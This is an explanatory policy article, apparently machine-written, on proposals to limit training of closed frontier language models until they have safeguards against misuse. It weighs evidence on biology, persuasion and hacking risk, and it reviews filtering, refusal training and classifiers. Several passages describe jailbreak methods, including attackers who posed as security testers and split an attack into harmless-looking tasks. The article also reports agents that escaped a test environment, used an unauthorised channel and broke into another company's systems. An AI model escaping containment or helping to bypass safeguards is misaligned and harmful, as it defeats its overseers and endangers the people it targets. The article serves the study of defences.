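# Limits on training large proprietary language models without strong safeguards against malicious use

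## What a limit on training would mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, including working computer code, by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. A small number of private companies train them, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and keep most of them closed, or proprietary. Customers of a closed model send requests to the company's servers and receive answers, but never get a copy of the model.

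Under the limit discussed here, a private company could not train a new frontier model until it had shown strong safeguards against malicious use, meaning measures that stop people from using the model for serious harm. Researchers and campaigners have put forward proposals of this kind since 2023, and some developers now partly agree with them. The proposals respond to the worry that a model that can find flaws in software for the company that wrote it can also find them for an extortionist. To prevent such misuse, a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, screen users' requests, verify their identities, and protect the model from theft. Several of these safeguards do not exist when training begins, so the effect of the limit depends heavily on how "until" is interpreted.

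### How developers make a closed model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. The stages overlap in practice, but their order matters because each one changes what the model can do and who can access it.

The developer first gathers and cleans the training text, much of it from the open internet. During pretraining, it runs billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains a broad range of information but has not been trained in what to refuse. Few people other than the developer's engineers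 work with it, though the chips may belong to a cloud company.

Post-training makes the base model useful. A large part of it is reinforcement learning, or RL, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights based on the attempts' scores. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) describes the version that helped turn OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT. People rank samples of the model's output, a separate "reward model" learns from the rankings to predict which text people will prefer, and the developer uses its scores to train the language model. In another version, the score comes from checking an answer, such as a mathematical result or a piece of code.

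Developers usually teach refusals during post-training as well, so that stage both makes a model safer to sell and gives it much of its skill. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when models are used, rather than from larger models alone. A model partway through training can be skilled before it has learned to refuse. OpenAI cautions in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training.

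Developers test models between rounds of training. Capability evaluations measure whether a model could help with, for example, a cyberattack. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get around the safeguards. Outsiders take part if the company lets them.

In the next stage, internal deployment, the company's staff use the model for practical work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. People outside the company know little about models in internal use, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out as an obstacle to oversight.

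A company releases a closed model through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. Those firms can build products on the model without access to its weights. The company can add filters, watch for suspicious accounts, cut users off and withdraw the model, which nobody can do once the weights are free to download.

The public has no ordinary way to misuse a closed model before its release. Until then, the danger comes from insiders, people the company has given early access, or thieves who copy the weights.

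### Kinds of limit

Suppose a company plans to pretrain a model from January to April, train it with RL from May to July, let staff use it from August and release it in October. People who call for "limits" on that company may mean quite different rules, which would apply at different points in this schedule.

A duty to report a training run applies in January or earlier. The company tells a regulator what it is about to train, and then trains it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) recommends registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing before writing stricter rules.

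A duty to publish a safety plan, which describes how a company will assess and handle dangerous models, need not apply to a particular training run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act in mind, is one such plan. OpenAI applies the plan's assessments to models it has deployed externally. For the risk that a model circumvents oversight, it also applies them in some cases to models it has deployed internally. Under a similar plan, the imaginary company would have to deal with misuse in October, long after training had finished.

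A condition on training is a requirement that the company must meet before it may start or continue a run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is acceptably safe, though OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration. The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They would delay the imaginary company in May at the earliest.

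Before pretraining, a developer has no model to test, so it cannot demonstrate that the model will refuse malicious requests or that a filter will catch what the model lets through. It can show that its servers would resist attempts to steal the model, that it has screened its training data, that the safeguards on its previous model held, and that it has made a binding commitment to stop if later tests go badly. A rule that required proof of the new model's refusals before pretraining would amount to a ban on training it.

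A company that needs a licence to train a model must wait for a public body to decide whether it has met the conditions. If no licence were required, the company could judge this for itself and face a penalty later if it was wrong. Anderljung and colleagues compare a licence to deploy a model with the approval of a medicine before sale. They find fewer precedents for a licence to develop one. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register, undergo security assessments and accept inspections. The requirements that Anderljung and colleagues sketch for AI developers include protecting the model against theft, keeping a register of safety incidents and assessing risks before each new training run. A company could show that it meets all of these before training starts.

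A ban or pause stops the January run no matter what the company can show. Some bans are hard to distinguish from conditions on training, since a ban that ends once developers prove some result is a condition that nobody can yet meet.

A rule that the company must pass tests before the October release is a limit on release. It doesn't restrict training, although a company that expected to fail the tests might decide not to spend the money on training.

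### Misuse and unauthorised action

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems that match highly skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They sort the dangers partly by who, if anyone, is the adversary. In misuse, the user is the adversary and instructs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly (in a very broad sense) causes harm that its developer did not intend. Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief global affairs officer in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, defines a misaligned model without mentioning adversaries, as one that pursues an objective in ways that violate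 human intent or established boundaries. "Unauthorised action" is a plainer term for this sort of harmful conduct, which nobody asked for.

The best-known AI incident of 2026 was an unauthorised action by OpenAI's agents, which are models that act through software tools with little supervision. In July, they escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation by the independent evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the break-in, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's article *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

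OpenAI then paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. This was a self-imposed limit on training, and misuse did not prompt it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the break-in and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical. That evidence is also relevant to misuse, because hacking ability at that level is dangerous whether or not a criminal directs it.

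Misuse and unauthorised action by a model call for partly different defences. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps prevent misuse, but a model may take an unauthorised action without receiving a harmful request. Disconnecting a training cluster from the internet can contain a model that acts without authorisation, but it doesn't stop a malicious customer from misusing the model after release. Shah and colleagues rely on monitoring and access control against both dangers. They also expect mixed cases, such as a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights.

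Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI systems with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Roughly, a system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want to cause harm. They think the conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse is avoidable in principle, and suggest reducing it through robustness, control methods and, above all, good governance.

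For a rule about training, misuse and unauthorised action differ largely in timing. Misuse needs a person with access, and the imaginary company widens access enormously in October. An unauthorised action can happen in May because it needs no customer. The events of 2026 are therefore a good reason for care during training, but they only indirectly support the claim that a company must first show safeguards against malicious use. Much of the year's argument about slowing down concerns unauthorised action.

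### The pause letter and *Frontier AI Regulation*

The best-known call to halt training is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to pause quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to develop shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

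The letter did not explain how to measure "more powerful". It focused on lost jobs, machines that might replace people and loss of control, and touched on misuse only in a line about propaganda. OpenAI had written that independent review before training future systems might at some point become important. The signatories replied that this point had come, but no such general pause followed.

*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared that July and made a more detailed case. Its contributors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes, though according to a note in the paper, not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper gave three reasons for regulating frontier models in particular.

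They called one the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance improves smoothly with more computing and data, but particular abilities can appear suddenly, though they acknowledge that researchers dispute this. Users also keep discovering new abilities after release. For instance, telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers. A regulator who waits for proof that a model is dangerous may therefore get that proof too late.

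The deployment safety problem is that nobody can reliably prevent harmful use of a publicly accessible model. Attackers keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards, and whether an output does harm often depends on context the developer never sees. For example, the same persuasive paragraph can appear in a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

In discussing proliferation, the authors observed that making a frontier model costs vastly more than running one, so many more people can afford to misuse a model than to build it. When Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on public websites within a week. Keeping a model closed rules out deliberate release of its weights, but the weights could still be stolen and rivals could still imitate the model. According to the authors, rivals commonly matched or improved on new results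 within one or two years.

Anderljung and colleagues then listed ways a government might secure compliance, from least to most severe: voluntary certification, a supervisory authority that can fine developers or shut them out of the market, and a licence to deploy a frontier model and potentially to develop one. They gave several reasons for licensing development. A model can be stolen before deployment. Staff and paid testers use models before release, which blurs the line between development and deployment. And a company may never release a model, but instead sell products made with it. The theft argument links training to misuse most directly, and it supports requiring security more obviously than requiring models to refuse harmful requests well.

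The authors reserved licensing, their strongest option, for the highest-risk activities and thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. They warned that hasty rules could become hard to change, burden safety research and strengthen incumbents. Critics of licensing also object that no regulator could enforce it.

### The range of answers now

Some people want no special rule and would let companies decide what to train, subject to the general law. Others would have developers report large training runs and publish safety plans, but would not otherwise restrict training. A stricter position would require tests or a licence before a model is released. Lehane, with several safety proposals taking shape in Congress, asks for mandatory national requirements on the handful of laboratories at the frontier and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Jakub Pachocki,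 OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to commit to common limits on capability that they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone, as bdnews24 reported in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Making safeguards against malicious use a legal condition of training would go further, because a company that could not show them would have to wait even if its rivals had agreed to nothing. Supporters of a licence to train would have a public body decide on each company's evidence. The strictest of these proposals is a statement that the Future of Life Institute published in September 2025, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably.

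## How closed models are misused, and how much they add

To misuse a closed model, someone must either use it on its developer's servers or obtain the weights, or a good enough imitation of the model, and run it elsewhere. These routes become available at different points in the model's lifecycle, and a control applied at release can block only some of them.

### Routes to a closed model

The easiest way to misuse a closed model is through an ordinary account, because a fraudster's request can look just like a charity's. The developer can screen requests, check who its customers are, and reserve some capabilities for people it has vetted, all of which take effect at release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such a restriction for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released that September. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity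 work.

Some account holders defeat the safeguards with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier models, had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Better filters at release make jailbreaks slower to find. The company can close an account when it notices a jailbreak, but it can't take back the answers the model has already given.

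A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't have to get past the developer's filters. He needs enough chips to run the model, but he can retrain it until it stops refusing, and the developer can't cut off his access. Tests before release don't prevent this, because the weights can be stolen from the first days of training. Security during training helps. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for Astra and encrypted its checkpoints (the saved copies of a model's weights).

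A malicious insider might steal the weights or use the model at work. Companies keep versions with some or all safeguards switched off because evaluators need them to measure what a model can do, and an employee with access to one doesn't need a jailbreak. At the imaginary company that releases its model in October, the insider could start misusing it in the spring. A condition on release would not help with this, but vetting staff, logging their use of the model and limiting who can reach the weights would.

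In distillation, someone sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them. The copy is usually weaker overall but may learn a particular skill well. Whoever trains it decides whether it refuses anything, and the original developer has no control over it. Distillation requires access to the original model's outputs, so its developer can prevent it by withholding the model or slow it by limiting how much each customer may ask.

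### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the harm expected with the model available minus the harm expected without it. Expected harm depends on how often people try to cause harm, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. A model can increase any of these. If it lets a criminal attack thirty companies in the time he used to spend on three, it increases expected harm even if he learns nothing new from it.

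The hard part of measuring how much a closed model adds is deciding what attackers would have without it. They already have search engines, textbooks, hired experts, rival closed models and models that anyone can download. On hacking tasks, the downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by less than the 6 to 10 months that the AI Security Institute had measured in 2025. If four competing companies each compare their new model with all of these, each may correctly find that its own adds little, even if the four models together add a great deal.

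Assessing a rule that binds every frontier company means comparing against a world in which none of them has trained such a model. This makes the marginal risk larger than any single company's assessment would suggest, though it is smaller to the extent that attackers can turn to models the rule doesn't cover. Tests of a model on its own cannot determine the marginal risk, because they measure the model's capability and not what the attacker would have done without it.

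### Biology

A model that passes a virology exam may still be of little use to a beginner in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The 153 participants were recruited from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a common research tool.

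The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out the methods and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). Nine successes are too few for the difference between the groups to mean much. The trial was also much harder than its designers expected. They had assumed success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, they calculated only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

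There are signs of a smaller benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The language-model group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a modest hindrance, no effect, or more than a doubling. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. If the internet group's 6.6% success rate rose by that factor, about two more novices per hundred would succeed.

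This is unusually direct evidence about marginal risk, because the control group had everything that a search engine can find. It also measures the combined effect of the leading models, which is the right comparison for a rule that covers all of them. But the models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers, so people using the public versions might have gained less. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain, so the success rates don't measure the odds of making a weapon.

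Other features of the trial suggest it understates the present danger. The participants used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available partway through. Many did not use them well. In the language-model group, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. A two-point rise might also matter a good deal if many people tried, given the damage one success could do.

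The UK government's December 2025 announcement gives a more alarming account than the trial, reporting that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. The two findings may be compatible, since helping someone with one procedure is much less than enabling them to complete a whole sequence. But the announcement gives no figure for its claim, so the trial is the better guide to the size of the effect.

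### Persuasion

The evidence that models outperform people is much stronger for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did paid research beforehand and could win up to £1,000, but the AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further.

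Coaching human debaters didn't close the gap with the AI, but the AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under these limits. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far participants' views moved than the number of accurate claims, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

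In the last experiment, professional fundraisers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers' firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

These experiments involved no misuse, but a fraudster or propagandist could use the same skill through an ordinary account, with requests that look much like a charity's. The comparison with paid professionals also gives the result practical significance, because a campaign would otherwise have to hire such people.

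The added danger outside the experiment is probably much smaller than the gap measured in it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, they could not detect any effect on a new decision to donate. This fading matters less to a fraudster, who needs only one payment, than to someone trying to swing an election. Both would still have to get a stranger to read and reply for a quarter of an hour, whereas the study's participants had signed up to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

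### Hacking in tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

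Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that by May, Mythos Preview was completing the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, having failed at it a month earlier. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the two new models then exceeded that trend too.

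These scores depend partly on how much computing each attempt uses. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on the same two ranges and reports a log-linear relation, in which each doubling of computing brings roughly the same further progress, with no plateau observed. An attacker who can pay for more computing may therefore get further than a published score suggests.

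The ranges were also easy targets because they had no defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI also cautioned that such evaluations do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get from a model.

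OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra draws on tests against real software. The company could not rule out that level on 7 August, when it published OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached it. A model does so if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks.
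- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the underlying computer. It also found a way to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, includes tasks against current off-the-shelf products with no planted flaws. At the easy level, the success rate on these tasks rose from 14% with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 63% with Astra.

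Those results probably reflect more than skill at artificial puzzles. Still, the rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own product against its own definition. It describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access" and doesn't estimate how much harm will follow. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra two days later with stronger protections, so the rating led OpenAI to add safeguards rather than withhold the model from the public.

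In December 2026, AISI reported on a much harder range called Zero Energy, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps to resemble the network of a firm doing sensitive research. The range's computers had automated protection, and AISI planted no route for an attacker to find. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so skilled intrusion would be very cheap if the model worked as well outside the test.

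Whether it would is uncertain. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and switched off one of Windows' main protections for passwords, and nobody was watching the network. A misconfigured router also let the models skip the outer computers they were supposed to break into first. AISI still calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' ability, since a bigger budget or a human guide might take them further, but a poor one of their success against a company with a competent security team, which the test did not try to measure. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which matters most for misuse. Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models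 could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

### Attacks in the world

The best-documented misuse of a closed model in an actual attack dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group the company calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

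The attackers got past Claude's training by posing as employees of legitimate security firms and telling Claude it was helping to test defences. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an attack, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

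Some of Claude's results were also false or overstated, including passwords that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to check them. The operators relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source hacking tools. A well-funded state group could presumably have broken into some of these organisations anyway, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how many it would have reached without Claude. Claude's clear contribution was labour, which let a few people pursue many targets at once. Anthropic also predicts that less skilled groups could now potentially mount attacks on this scale, but GTG-1002 is weak evidence for that.

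This account comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used, and the company could see only their use of Claude. The safeguards did not stop the campaign from starting, but closed access let Anthropic eventually detect the sustained activity and ban the accounts over the following ten days. Anthropic could not have monitored the attackers or cut off their access if they had been running a stolen copy of the model.

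More serious disruption followed in the autumn of 2026. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reported that Canada found a breach in its export permit system, an attack forced parts of Britain's welfare and pensions department offline, and the European Commission temporarily shut down several applications. Officials said that AI had played a part in all three. The Canadian government added that many of the techniques and flaws were already well known, and that AI let attackers find and use them faster. This increases the danger, but it requires a much less capable model than one rated "Critical".

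It is harder to say whether closed models were responsible. According to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026), the European Union's security team reportedly detected ARTEX in the attack on the Commission. ARTEX is open-source software that uses a language model to run attacks largely on its own, and Microsoft has since also linked it to Chinese and North Korean hackers. The article does not name the model the Commission's attackers connected to ARTEX. The developer of a closed model could have cut them off, but a limit on closed models would not have affected the attack if they used a model that anybody can download.

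## Safeguards against misuse and how well they hold

Developers combine several safeguards because each blocks only some routes to misuse. When they add each safeguard also matters, because a company can only show a regulator safeguards that already exist.

### Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes documents on dangerous subjects before pretraining. A model will struggle to explain how to grow a dangerous virus if nothing in its training text described the method. In 2023, Ji and colleagues expected developers of large models to rely on other methods, partly because filtering had made one model worse at standard tests.

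*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported a more encouraging result from a later experiment, which trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a technical word list. More than 90% of documents passed this stage, and a small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, classified the rest. Sending so few documents to the second stage helped keep the filtering to less than 1% of the computing used for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

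The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so they discarded questions that other models could get right from the answers alone. In a harder version, which required models to rate each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated subjects.

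The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models, or training them further on a small, specialised dataset. Defences added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. Filtering is therefore one of the few safeguards that could hinder someone who steals the model, or an insider who uses a version without refusals. It should also limit distillation, since nobody can copy knowledge that the original model lacks.

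But the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and a government that had stolen a frontier model could use far more computing power. The models were also far smaller than frontier models, and a larger one might work out some of the missing steps from general science. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could use a passage containing the answer when given one, but they point out that this adds little danger if the passage is easy to find, because the user could read it without a model.

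Filtering training data is probably a poor defence against hacking, because models learn to write secure software and to recognise insecure software from much of the same code. Persuasion would be even harder to separate from ordinary writing. It is also hard to tell how well frontier companies filter. O'Brien and colleagues found that several had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

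### Teaching the model to refuse

During post-training, developers reward a model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI also uses other models to generate jailbreaks and trains the new model to resist them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on a fixed set of jailbreaks, Astra refused 98.2% of the most serious biological requests and 91.5% of the hacking requests, compared with 10.3% and 59.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

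This comparison favors Astra, because OpenAI had generated the jailbreaks to defeat earlier models. Astra's own scores are more credible, since half the jailbreaks came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. But real attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the hacking jailbreaks, and at that rate someone who tried 20 would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. This figure doesn't estimate the actual danger, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that surround the model in use. Still, a small failure rate offers little protection against a persistent attacker if there are no other safeguards.

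The main drawback of safeguards is that models sometimes refuse legitimate questions. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra avoided needlessly refusing 97.8% of harmless requests, compared with 98.9% for Sol.

Refusals deter casual misuse through an ordinary account and make jailbreaks harder to find. But anyone who has the model's weights can remove the refusals cheaply with basic techniques, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

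### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic built for its Claude models. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and used a language model to generate examples of both. They used these examples to train one classifier that screens requests and another that scores each answer as the model produces it, so the system can stop the answer partway through.

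In one test, 405 people were invited to attack an early version of a safeguard, with up to $15,000 offered for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden requests in a subject. The attackers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

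That version also refused many harmless requests. A more practical version refused over 95% of jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It blocked an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The impressive result against human attackers came from the version that refused many harmless requests, not from the more practical one.

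Anthropic's later paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reports that attackers found 13 further serious weaknesses in the older design over 695,000 queries. Four were universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours to find. The researchers then tried a classifier that judges each answer together with the request that prompted it. Attackers found two serious weaknesses in it over 226,000 queries, a little under half the earlier rate, and the only universal jailbreak took 100 hours to find.

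The new classifier took about 50% more computing to run than the old system. To reduce this, the researchers added a first check that needs little computing and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding classifier. They later based the first check on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while answering. The final system used less than a fortieth of the computing that the single classifier had needed, and flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that drew out all eight target answers in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

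The strength of this evidence depends on who was attacking. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme had also failed to find such a jailbreak in an intermediate version of the system, but expert attackers outside the programme then found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

A jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards may still yield poor advice. Cunningham and colleagues found that two successful jailbreaks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. They expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

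OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for Astra. If the activations suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. SecureBio's test requests were presumably much harder than ordinary traffic.

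### How long safeguards hold against experts

The UK AI Security Institute has defeated the safeguards of every system it has tested, and it also measures how much effort this takes. In one comparison, it tried to make two models released six months apart answer forbidden biological questions. An expert needed 10 minutes to succeed with the first model, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

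Safeguards are strongest for biology, so this probably overstates the general improvement. In a talk published as *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies said that one model's safeguards took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Hacking safeguards had improved by 2026, though not enough to stop experts from bypassing them. Digital Watch reported that the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied. Digital Today reported that finding it took about 6 hours.

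The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relation between a model's ability and how well its safeguards resist attack, with differences in ability accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance. It attributes the variation mainly to how much effort and money companies put into their safeguards. This supports regulation, since a company with weak safeguards could apparently improve them considerably by spending more on them.

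One person could put in seven hours within a working week, and a state hacking group could do so easily. But an attacker has to make those attempts through accounts that the developer can watch and close, and the developer can fix the weakness once it learns of it. The institute also cautions that a model's compliance may not lead to harm, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. It sees strong safeguards on the most capable models mainly as a way to give defenders time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and common elsewhere.

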